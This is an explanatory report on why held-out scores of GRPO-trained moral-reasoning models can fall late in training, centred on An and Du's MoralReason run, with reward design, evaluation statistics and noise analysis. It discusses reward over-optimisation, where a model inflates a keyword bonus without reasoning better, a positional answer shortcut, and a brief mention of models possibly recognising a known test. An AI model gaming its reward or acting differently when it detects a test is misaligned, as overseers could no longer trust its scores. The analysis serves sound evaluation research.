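# Why held-out scores of fine-tuned moral-reasoning models can fall late in training

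## How moral-reasoning models are trained and tested on unseen dilemmas

A moral-reasoning model is a language model fine-tuned to reason through a moral dilemma in writing and then choose an action. Developers often want the choice to follow one ethical framework. A utilitarian picks the action with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. A deontologist asks which duties and prohibitions apply, and may follow them even when breaking one would lead to a better outcome. A virtue ethicist asks what a kind, honest or brave person would do.

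Utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics often recommend the same action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of a person who plainly needs help. A utilitarian would help because it increases well-being, a deontologist because a rule such as the Golden Rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist because helping is benevolent. A model cannot learn from such cases which framework to use, so developers look for dilemmas where the frameworks give different answers. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) includes one about a wounded enemy combatant who cannot fight now but soon will. Its answer key labels killing the combatant as the utilitarian choice and refusing as the choice of both deontology and virtue ethics. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial language model, produced that key by reasoning from each framework in turn. A high score on such dilemmas therefore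 means that a model agrees with another model's reading of a framework, not that its choices are morally right.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given example answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). SFT adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the tokens of the example answer become more likely. For an example answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a dilemma $x$, training minimises

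$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token of the example, given the dilemma and the tokens before it. Lambert, in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that this is the same loss as in pretraining, the model's original training on general text. The difference is that developers leave the prompt out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers and not to write dilemmas.

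The example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) never change, so a model can lower its loss by memorising them without learning the moral principles behind them. An and Du share this concern. They use a short SFT stage to teach the model to write out its reasoning before its decision, and they rely on reinforcement learning to teach the framework.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and the developer supplies only a score, the reward. Most of the moral-reasoning work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues introduced it for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes like this:

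1. Take a dilemma from the training set and sample K answers from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ. An and Du sample 4; the mathematics work sampled 64.
2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Compute each answer's advantage, meaning how much better its reward is than the average of its group.
4. Change the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage less so.
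5. Optionally, penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this stage of training.

The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

In an example from a course by Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used open-source machine-learning software, four answers in a group of eight are right (reward 1) and four are wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.53, so each right answer has an advantage of about +0.94 and each wrong one about −0.94. If only one of the eight were right, the mean would drop to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.35, and the right answer's advantage would be about +2.5. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the dilemma affects that update only through the optional penalty.

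Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups of answers with lopsided rewards. This may help because a rare good answer to a hard dilemma is very informative, but it also magnifies the effect of a single mistaken reward. Researchers disagree on whether to keep the division. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model to argue dilemmas from classic novels. They dropped the division and subtracted only the average reward of the other answers from each answer's own.

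The full objective, in the compact form that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, use for their own moral-reasoning experiments, is to maximise the average over dilemmas of

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the weights now being updated, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. This ratio starts at 1. Once it has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the rewarded direction, the clip removes any gain from moving it further, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model.

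The last term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and it is zero when the two match. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.9, the estimate for that token is about 0.14.

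Both restraints can be absent in practice. The clip matters only when developers make several updates from one batch of answers. With a single update, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is still 1 at the time of the update, so the clip has no effect. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the software on which An and Du based their training, makes a single update by default, and its 2026 version also sets $\beta$ to zero by default because several recent studies found the KL term inessential. However, Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a KL penalty as part of most implementations that train on human preferences as of 2026. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues keep one, measured against their starting model. With one update per batch and no KL term, nothing in the objective keeps the model near its starting point. How far it moves then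 depends largely on the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, and on how long training runs.

### Where the reward comes from

Software can check the final answer to a mathematics problem but not to a moral dilemma, so each group of researchers has had to build a substitute for that check. An and Du compare the chosen action with their answer key and add a bonus for words typical of the framework. Zhang and colleagues use rubrics that people wrote for each dilemma. Their reward is the weighted share of desirable points that an answer covers minus the weighted share of undesirable ones, so it runs from −1 to 1.

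They trained a small model to imitate GPT-5's verdicts, because having GPT-5 apply those rubrics throughout training would have cost too much. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on real-world dilemmas, but only 69% on questions that require a particular philosophical theory. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the model being trained compare pairs of its own answers for quality of argument.

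Each of these rewards is a proxy for good reasoning, so a model can increase its reward without reasoning better. The 69% figure suggests there is a fair amount of room to do so when the task is to follow a named framework.

### Steps, passes, seeds and checkpoints

A training step is one update of the weights. A pass over the data, or epoch, uses every training example once. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues paired 156 dilemmas with five frameworks to make 780 prompts, and two passes took about 48 steps, or roughly 32 prompts per step. With repeated passes, a model can memorise the training examples. In SFT, it trains on the same answer text in every pass. In GRPO, it writes new answers each time, but the dilemma stays the same, as does the answer key if there is one.

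The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the dilemmas and the answers sampled. Changing only the seed produces a somewhat different model, so a single run cannot show how much of the rise and fall in its scores is due to chance. Lambert writes that post-training needs several seeds, though to get the best final model rather than to measure this variation.

During a training run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular steps. They score each checkpoint on the same dilemmas to get a curve of performance against training time. They can use this curve to choose which checkpoint to keep after the run, or to stop the run early when performance no longer improves.

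### What counts as an unseen dilemma

A held-out score is a score on examples that developers did not use for training. Careful developers use two held-out sets. They consult the validation set while they work, for instance to pick a checkpoint, and use the test set only to report how good the chosen checkpoint is. Every score depends partly on luck, and the checkpoint with the highest of several validation scores tends to be a lucky one, so developers need fresh dilemmas to measure how good it is.

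Dilemmas can also be unseen in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, they come from the same source as the training dilemmas but were not used in training. They share a format, a style and usually the same source for the answer key. In the strong sense, they differ in kind from the training dilemmas. Researchers call such examples out-of-distribution (OOD), but they use the term differently. An and Du call their evaluation scores OOD only because their training and evaluation scenarios do not overlap, though both sets come from MoralChoice, an existing dataset of short two-option dilemmas. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues train on conflicts from novels and test on fables, everyday advice posts and MoralChoice.

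MoralChoice is thus OOD for one model but not for the other, because whether a benchmark is OOD depends on the model's training data. This affects how to interpret a falling score. A model that gets worse on fables may have lost an ability that its training never exercised. A drop on dilemmas from the same source as the training set is more surprising and calls for a closer look, because the model is training on nearly the same task.

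An and Du don't mention any framework in their test prompts, so any use of one has to come from the model's weights. If the prompt named the framework, the test would partly measure how well the model follows instructions.

### A score that peaks and then falls

Developers hope to see the training reward and the held-out score rise together and level off. In the pattern at issue they separate. The training reward holds steady or keeps climbing, while the held-out score rises for a while, reaches a peak and then declines, so that the last checkpoint is worse on unseen dilemmas than one from the middle of the run. An and Du's deontological model did this, peaking at step 75 of 150. The candidate explanations are:

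- Measurement error: the model did not get worse, and the fall comes from testing on too few dilemmas or from the randomness of sampled answers.
- Overfitting: the model learned features of the training dilemmas that do not carry over to new ones.
- Reward over-optimisation: the model went on raising its reward past the point where doing so still improved what the reward was meant to measure.
- Optimisation instability: the updates themselves made large or erratic changes to the model.

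People often confuse overfitting with over-optimisation. One chapter of Lambert's textbook uses "over-optimization" for any loss of out-of-distribution performance that comes from learning too much from a reward, which would include much overfitting. Elsewhere, Lambert distinguishes the two more sharply, in a way that is more useful for diagnosis. In overfitting, the training and held-out scores measure the same task on different examples, and the model fails to generalise. An over-optimised model may generalise well, but what it has learned to do better everywhere is earn a reward that was not quite the right target.

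If the training reward is higher for answers that contain the word "duty", an over-optimised model uses the word more often on both old and new dilemmas. Its reward rises on both, but its decisions do not improve and may get worse. An overfitted model has memorised answers to particular dilemmas, such as refusing in the wounded-combatant dilemma, which does not help it with the next one. Scoring answers to unseen dilemmas with the training reward would help distinguish the two problems, because that reward should keep rising under over-optimisation and stall or fall under overfitting.

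Testing the same checkpoints on more dilemmas should reduce measurement error. Instability is more likely to show in the records of the run, for example as a sudden jump in KL divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted, or a collapse in the variety of its answers. But Hugging Face's software logs KL divergence only when the KL penalty is on, and the 2026 default settings leave it off, so runs with those settings have no KL record.

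## The training run in which the score rose and then fell

An and Du, of the University of California, Merced, released *MoralReason* as a preprint in November 2025 and published it in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. They asked whether a model that learns an ethical framework on some dilemmas will apply it to others. They trained three copies of a small language model, one each on deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and scored each copy on unseen dilemmas throughout training. Only the deontological score rose to a peak midway through training and then fell. The utilitarian score rose until the last step, and the virtue score never exceeded its starting value.

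### The dilemmas and their labels

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, built the MoralChoice dataset to survey the moral preferences of 28 language models. An and Du used its 680 ambiguous items, in which neither action is clearly better. They describe these as dilemmas on which human annotators disagreed, but that isn't quite right. Scherrer and colleagues asked annotators for a preference only on the unambiguous items. For the ambiguous items, they asked annotators which moral rules each action would break, and they judged for themselves that the dilemmas were ambiguous.

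With one label per framework for each dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4's answer key has 2,040 entries. Two of the dilemmas, with the number of the action Claude chose under each framework:

| Dilemma | Action 1 | Action 2 | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wounded enemy combatant cannot fight now but soon will | Refuse to kill | Kill | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| An armed abuser threatens to kill a victim and ignores a police officer's commands | Keep ordering the abuser to drop the weapon | Shoot | 2 | 2 | 2 |

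An and Du removed every dilemma on which the three labels agreed, including the police dilemma. This left 171 dilemmas, and they trained on the first 119 and tested on the last 50.

With two actions and three frameworks, every remaining dilemma has one framework standing alone against the other two. An and Du don't print how often each stands alone, but it follows from figures they do print. Over all 680 dilemmas, the utilitarian label is action 1 in 398 and the deontological label is action 1 in 508, and the correlation $\phi$ between the two labels is 0.54. With $p_U = 398/680$ and $p_D = 508/680$, the number of dilemmas in which both labels are action 1 is

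$$680\left(p_U\,p_D + \phi\sqrt{p_U(1-p_U)\,p_D(1-p_D)}\right) \approx 376$$

That leaves 132 dilemmas in which the deontological label is action 1 and the utilitarian label is not, and 22 in which the reverse is true, so these two frameworks disagree on 154. The same calculation gives about 116 disagreements between utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and about 72 between deontology and virtue ethics. The three figures add up to 342, twice 171, because each dilemma contains two disagreeing pairs. Utilitarianism therefore disagrees with both other frameworks in about 99 of the 171 dilemmas, deontology in 55 and virtue ethics in 17.

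The counts also show that the order of the actions could serve as a shortcut. The instructions for generating the ambiguous dilemmas specified a first action that keeps a moral rule and a second that breaks it, which probably explains why the deontological label is so often action 1. The test prompt that An and Du print lists action 1 as option A and action 2 as option B. A model that always answered A without reading the dilemma would match the deontological label in at least 132 of the 171 dilemmas (77%), and one that always answered B would match the utilitarian label at least as often.

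Scherrer and colleagues guarded against this kind of error by asking every question in three wordings and with the actions in both orders. They found that some small models' answers depended on the order. An and Du do not mention changing the order, so their models may have learned, in part, to pick a particular letter.

### The training

All three runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with about 4 billion weights that had only been pretrained. For the short SFT stage that taught it to reason before deciding, An and Du used the first 20% of the training set for each framework. They took equal shares so that this stage would not favour any framework.

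Each framework then had its own GRPO run of at most 150 steps, with four sampled answers per dilemma. The learning rate started at 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the default in the Hugging Face software, and decreased linearly. If it reached zero at step 150, it had halved by step 75, and the second half of the run accounted for only a quarter of the learning rate summed over all steps.

The reward for each answer had two parts. The first depended on the decision:

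- +3 if the chosen action matched the label for the target framework
- −1 if it did not
- −3 if a rule-based program could not tell which action the model had chosen

The second part added a bonus of 0.3 for each word in the model's reasoning that appeared on a list of terms typical of the framework, up to a maximum of 2, which took seven words to reach. An and Du chose this cap so that vocabulary could never make up for a wrong decision: a wrong choice earned at most 1 in total, and a right choice at least 3. However, when all four answers gave the same action, the bonus alone determined their ranking.

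### The alignment score

The test asked a different question from the reward, namely how far the model's choices favoured one framework over the other two. The calculation begins with a raw score for each framework $f$:

$$s^f(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{k} \pi_\theta(a_{i,k}\mid x_i)\,a^f_{i,k}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{k} a^f_{i,k}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_{i,k}\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model chooses action $k$ in dilemma $i$, and $a^f_{i,k}$ is 1 if the answer key assigns that action to the framework and 0 otherwise. In almost every dilemma, the key assigns one action to each framework, so the raw score is roughly the share of dilemmas in which the model chooses that framework's action.

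A softmax then turns the three raw scores into three numbers that add up to 1:

$$\tilde{s}^f(\theta) = \frac{\exp(s^f(\theta)/\tau)}{\sum_{f'}\exp(s^{f'}(\theta)/\tau)}$$

The formula gives the alignment score. Its temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly it exaggerates differences between the raw scores, so a score of 0.657 does not mean that the model chose the deontological action 65.7% of the time.

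The deontological score is relative, so it can fall while the number of deontological choices stays the same. Suppose that late in training a model stops choosing the deontological action in a dilemma where the other action is both the utilitarian and the virtue choice, and starts choosing it in a dilemma where it is also the virtue choice but not the utilitarian one. The model makes as many deontological and utilitarian choices as before but two more virtue choices, so its deontological score drops.

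The score could also fall if the model's answers became harder to parse. If unreadable answers counted for no framework, all three raw scores would shrink towards zero and the leading framework's alignment score would move towards one third. An and Du don't explain how they treated unreadable answers. A falling curve could mean that the model was following deontology less often, that it was siding with a rival framework in different places, or that it was writing answers that were harder to parse. The raw scores and the number of unreadable answers at each checkpoint would distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports neither.

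### The three runs

| Run | Score for its own framework before GRPO | Best score | Step of best score | Other two scores at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 | 150 | deontological 0.014, virtue 0.022 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 | 75 | utilitarian 0.265, virtue 0.079 |
| Virtue | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0 | utilitarian 0.207, deontological 0.207 |

An and Du discuss the deontological decline in a single clause, "suggesting potential overfitting or instability beyond that point", but they did not test either explanation. To look for overfitting, they could have scored the same checkpoints on the 119 training dilemmas and checked whether that score kept rising while the held-out score fell. A second run with a new seed would have shown whether the score peaked again at about the same step, and a run with a lower learning rate would have tested for instability. The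 score fell in the half of the run when the learning rate was lower, which is only weak evidence against instability because small updates can still do harm if they keep pushing the model in a bad direction.

The published training reward doesn't settle why the score fell either. An and Du plot only the part of the reward that depends on the decision, and it varies a great deal from step to step in all three runs. They attribute this to sampling answers at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model produce varied responses. They don't publish a curve for the keyword bonus, so a reader cannot check whether the deontological model used more and more of the rewarded vocabulary as its test score fell.

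The scores at the peak, step 75, are also odd. A model that always followed the deontological labels would agree with virtue ethics in about 99 of the 171 dilemmas and with utilitarianism in only 17, so its virtue score should be well above its utilitarian score. The reported scores are in the reverse order, 0.079 for virtue and 0.265 for utilitarianism. An and Du write that both scores dropped from the baseline, but 0.265 is higher than the utilitarian baseline of 0.207.

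Swapping the two numbers would fix both problems, but the text and the figure report them the same way, so the mix-up would have to have happened before either was produced. If the numbers are right, the best deontological checkpoint sided with utilitarianism more often than with virtue ethics where those two disagreed. It would then have learned something other than a consistent deontology, and its later decline would be the loss of a rather strange pattern of choices. It also would not have been always answering A, because a model that did so would also score higher on virtue ethics than on utilitarianism, unless the last 50 dilemmas differ a lot from the rest.

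The utilitarian run is the study's success, but its highest score came at the final step. The score might have levelled off or fallen if training had continued through steps 151 to 300, so the run is weak evidence that utilitarian training is more stable than deontological training. The shortcut would also produce these scores, since a model that always answered B would score high on utilitarianism and low on the other two.

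In the virtue run, the score fell as training proceeded, without rising first. An and Du attribute the lack of improvement to a bias towards virtue ethics that the base model already had, possibly from its pretraining data. Such a bias might explain why the score didn't rise, but it doesn't explain why it fell. Further training lowered the score for the target framework in two of the three runs.

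The SFT stage is another possible source of the head start. The training sets for the three frameworks contain the same dilemmas with different answers. If the SFT examples came from the disagreement dilemmas, the action two frameworks agreed on appeared twice as often as the other. Virtue ethics is in the majority in about 154 of the 171 disagreement dilemmas, so a model that learned to pick the more common answer would appear to favor virtue ethics. An and Du measured their baseline before GRPO, but they do not make clear whether they did so before or after SFT. Scoring the model before and after SFT would have shown which stage the bias came from.

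### How the best scores were chosen

For each framework, An and Du report the highest score the model reached during training. The 0.450 improvement for deontology in the abstract is thus the gain at step 75, not at the end of the run. A developer who trained for 150 steps and kept the last model would have had a worse one. An and Du also chose the best checkpoint using the same 50 dilemmas that supply the reported score, with no separate validation set, which tends to inflate the result. The utilitarian figure is less susceptible to this because the best checkpoint was also the last, so someone who never looked at the curve would have kept it anyway.

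The test dilemmas may be even closer to the training ones than their shared source suggests. Scherrer and colleagues wrote 100 ambiguous dilemmas by hand, ten for each of ten moral rules such as not killing and not deceiving. They then had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate more, giving it five of the handwritten ones as examples each time. A test dilemma and a training dilemma can therefore be modelled on the same handwritten ones. Tennant and colleagues had earlier trained models to play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and An and Du criticise those experiments because the training and test scenarios were too similar to demonstrate generalisation. The same objection applies to An and Du's own test, though less strongly.

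The order of the dilemmas may have made the test harder. An and Du trained on the first 119 dilemmas and tested on the last 50, and they do not mention shuffling them. If the file groups dilemmas by moral rule, the training set could be mostly about killing and pain, and the test set mostly about promises and duties. A model might then improve on what the two sets share and later specialise in the subjects of the training set. Repeating the evaluation with a random split would show whether the order matters.

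### What is missing from the published record

Several details that bear on the decline are absent from both versions of the paper and from the An and Du project page:

- **Seeds.** The paper describes one run per framework and gives no seed, so the peak at step 75 could be an accident.
- **The softmax temperature.** Without $\tau$, nobody can convert an alignment score back into a number of choices directly.
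- **The KL coefficient.** The software's default doesn't help, because it changed. Hugging Face set it to 0.04 in version 0.14 of its library and Hugging Face had set it to zero by version 0.22, and the paper does not identify the version used. The deontological model may have trained with a KL penalty or without one.
- **Gradient accumulation.** This is the number of small batches that the software combines into one update. The paper gives a batch size of 1 per device "with gradient accumulation" but not how much, nor how many devices, so the 150 steps may have covered the training dilemmas little more than once or many times.
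- **The deontological score after step 75.** It appears only as a line on a graph. The text gives no value for step 150, and so no figure for the size of the fall.
- **The test procedure.** The model answered at a low temperature of 0.1, which makes its answers fairly repeatable, but the number of answers per dilemma and the number of checkpoints scored are both missing.

The paper refers readers to an appendix for the keyword lists and the prompts used to produce the labels, but neither the preprint nor the conference version includes an appendix. The keyword lists would be especially useful because anyone who repeated the run could use them to count how often the rewarded words appeared before and after step 75.

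## How large a fall the test could detect

With 50 test dilemmas, a few changed decisions can move the deontological score a long way, because the softmax in the alignment score magnifies small differences. Two to four changed decisions could be enough to lower it from its peak of 0.657 to below 0.5. That estimate and the unsourced figures below are this report's calculations, not An and Du's. They are based on the published scores and a few assumptions, which are stated where they are used.

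### What the softmax temperature could be

The size of the magnification depends on the softmax temperature $\tau$, which An and Du do not give. (The 0.1 in their test settings is the sampling temperature.) But the published scores put a ceiling on it. The ratio of two alignment scores depends only on the gap between the raw scores:

$$\ln\frac{\tilde{s}^{U}}{\tilde{s}^{D}} = \frac{s^{U}-s^{D}}{\tau}$$

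For the best utilitarian checkpoint, the left side is $\ln(0.964/0.014) \approx 4.23$. Raw scores run from 0 to 1, so the gap is at most 1 and $\tau$ is at most $1/4.23$, or about 0.24.

The true value of $\tau$ is probably lower. Utilitarianism and virtue ethics disagree in about 116 of the 171 dilemmas, or 68%. If the 50 test dilemmas have the same mix, the raw scores for those two frameworks can't differ by more than 0.68. The utilitarian checkpoint scored 0.964 for utilitarianism and 0.022 for virtue ethics, so $\tau$ would have to be at most about 0.18.

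The published scores don't set a lower limit on the fall the test could detect, but they do suggest that An and Du scored more than one answer per dilemma, or that the answer key is missing a label or two. If each framework had 50 labels and the model gave one answer to each of 50 dilemmas, raw scores would differ by multiples of 1/50, and no temperature up to 0.24 fits all the published scores under that constraint.

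### How many decisions a fall represents

Suppose each framework has 50 labels, and the model switches away from the deontological action only in dilemmas where deontology stands alone. Each switch lowers the deontological raw score by 0.02 and raises the other two by 0.02. That multiplies the odds $\tilde{s}^D/(1-\tilde{s}^D)$ by $e^{-0.04/\tau}$. Starting from 0.657, the alignment score becomes:

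| Switched decisions | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.18$ | $\tau = 0.236$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Switches in other dilemmas lower the score less. If deontology and virtue ethics agree with each other but not with utilitarianism, one switch at $\tau = 0.1$ lowers the score to 0.58 instead of 0.56.

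The softmax also makes some curves look steadier than others. At $\tau = 0.18$, one switched decision changes a score of 0.657 by about 0.05 but the utilitarian model's score of 0.964 by only about 0.01. The utilitarian curve could therefore look stable near its top even if that model's decisions changed as often between checkpoints as the other model's, which is a reason not to give much weight to the contrast between the two runs.

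### Comparing two checkpoints on the same dilemmas

One might test whether the model was less deontological at step 150 than at step 75 by comparing the two percentages as if they came from separate samples. If both rates are near one half and each is measured on its own 50 dilemmas, the difference between them has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.10. The difference would have to reach ten decisions out of 50 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

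That comparison wastes information, because both checkpoints answered the same dilemmas. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference in scores on each question. If two models tend to do well on the same questions, the variation they share cancels out and the comparison becomes more precise.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the standard paired method is the exact McNemar test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes the procedure and uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with a rival. The test discards decisions that are the same in both models. If the models are equally good, each remaining decision is as likely to favour one as the other, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

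If three decisions switch, all away from deontology, the two-sided p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$. Five such switches give 0.06 and six give 0.03, so at least six are needed for significance. If one decision switches towards deontology, eight must switch away from it for the result to be significant.

In the table above, six switches correspond to a fall to 0.41 at the highest possible temperature, to 0.34 at a temperature of 0.18, and to 0.15 at a temperature of 0.1. A fall to 0.5 would look dramatic on the graph but would not be significant at any of these temperatures.

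The test would also miss many real declines. Suppose a later checkpoint had stopped giving the deontological answer in 12% of all such dilemmas and started giving it in none. A sample of 50 would then contain six or more switches only about 56% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a paired Bayesian interval for comparisons with so few questions. The interval gives a range of plausible sizes for the decline, which would be more useful here than reporting only "not significant".

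The rise before the peak is harder to attribute to chance. Between the start of GRPO and step 75, the deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 and the virtue score fell from 0.586 to 0.079. Changes that large require a net switch of about eight decisions at $\tau = 0.1$, or about 14 at $\tau = 0.18$, in dilemmas where deontology and virtue ethics disagree. Unless the temperature was well below 0.1, training probably changed the model's choices. The fall after the peak may involve far fewer decisions.

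### Noise in the answers

A model's decisions can switch between runs even when the model hasn't changed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four large models 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, three times each with no change to the text. Depending on the model, between 4% and 13% of the dilemmas did not get the same verdict all three times. On a test of 50 dilemmas, that would be two to seven.

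The figure may not apply exactly to An and Du's model. Those models chose among five verdicts at a sampling temperature of 0.4, while An and Du's much smaller model chose between two actions at 0.1. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, and An and Du used only ambiguous dilemmas. Random switches also go in both directions, so they partly cancel. If three decisions switch at random, there is a one in eight chance that all three go against deontology.

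Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise in the scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn randomness in the answers into larger differences between questions.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 can also exaggerate small changes between checkpoints. If a model gives its decision in a single token, this temperature multiplies the log-odds of that decision by ten. If training then lowers the probability of the deontological action from 52% to 48% at temperature 1, its probability in the test drops from 69% to 31%. An and Du's model writes out its reasoning first, so these exact numbers don't apply, but a low temperature still favours whichever line of reasoning is slightly more likely, so a tiny change in the weights can flip the decision.

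Miller's alternative is to keep the normal temperature, sample several answers to each question and average them. In an example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, sampling four answers instead of one halves the variance of the overall score. Averaging would suit the alignment score well because its formula requires the probability of each action rather than a single choice.

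### New dilemmas and new wordings

Repeating the test on the same 50 dilemmas can't show whether another 50 would have given a different curve. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A training curve shows only prediction noise, because every checkpoint answers the same questions.

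On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger at a sampling temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, with about the same total. If moral dilemmas behave similarly, testing at 0.1 mostly replaced prediction noise in the deontological score with data noise, which the graph can't show, and removed little of the total. This is an extrapolation, because all of Wang's data come from tasks with right and wrong answers.

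For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ near one half and 50 dilemmas, the standard error is about 0.07. If a model chose the deontological action in 25 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 36% to 64%. This interval describes the uncertainty in one checkpoint's rate on dilemmas in general. Comparing two checkpoints requires a different margin, because they are tested on the same dilemmas and so have much of their error in common.

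Bowyer and colleagues warn that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst when scores are near 0 or 1. For a model that chose the utilitarian action in 48 of 50 dilemmas, the usual formula gives a range from 0.91 to 1.01, which includes impossible values above 1. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements they recommend, gives 0.87 to 0.99.

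Even these ranges assume that the dilemmas are independent, but a model that gets one MoralChoice dilemma wrong may well get others based on the same handwritten examples wrong too. Miller shows how to correct for such clusters. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions concern the same passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the naive one. Nobody has published a corrected figure for An and Du's test, but 0.07 is probably too small.

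Each dilemma also has only one wording. The closest evidence is from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, who also used ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas. Reversing the order of the two options flipped their starting model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs, and in 6.6% after GRPO. On 50 dilemmas, that is about seven verdicts before training and three after. A fixed option order can't by itself make a curve fall, but it can determine which checkpoint scores best.

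How much other changes of wording matter depends on the kind of change:

- Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, about as many as asking again. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, which is the order An and Du use, flipped 22.8% on a smaller sample.
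- *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding negative but irrelevant text lowered the probability of the moral action by 5–15%. That was on MoralChoice's unambiguous dilemmas, where the better action is supposed to be obvious.
- In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), rewording a single insider-trading scenario strongly changed how often four models broke the rules. Three other models never broke them in any version, either because they were robust or because they had learned to recognise a well-known test.

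Stable answers can also be a bad sign. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small edits that changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". On a scale from −4 to +4, people's ratings moved by 2.20 on average, while those of GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, moved by 0.42.

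A test of moral reasoning therefore needs both harmless rewordings and edits that reverse which action is deontological. A checkpoint that always picks option A would pass every rewording that kept the options in the same order, but it would fail the reversals.

### New training runs

More dilemmas and more answers would measure An and Du's model precisely, but only further training runs with new seeds could show how much of the peak at step 75 was due to luck in training.

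The best measurements of this kind come from pretraining. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with about a billion weights each. Ten differed only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of the training data. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between these runs were largely those whose scores varied most between late checkpoints of a single run. One such model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints.

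On 50 dilemmas, a range of 1.7 points would be less than one dilemma, so a fall of several decisions looks large by comparison. But pretraining uses vast amounts of text, and a model is changing slowly by its last checkpoints. The deontological model learned from only 119 dilemmas, so the course of its training probably depended more on luck.

Item-level statistics also cannot replace extra runs. When Wang compared models that differed only in training seed, one benchmark showed more significant differences than chance would produce and another showed fewer. Even if a McNemar test showed convincingly that the step-150 model in An and Du's run was worse than the step-75 model, a second run might still improve to the end.

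### Why the highest score exaggerates the fall

An and Du's choice of the best score inflates the peak more if they scored more checkpoints. Suppose they scored seven, one every 25 steps from 0 to 150, which would fit the reported peaks at steps 0, 75 and 150. If all seven were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score would be on average 1.35 standard deviations above the true value.

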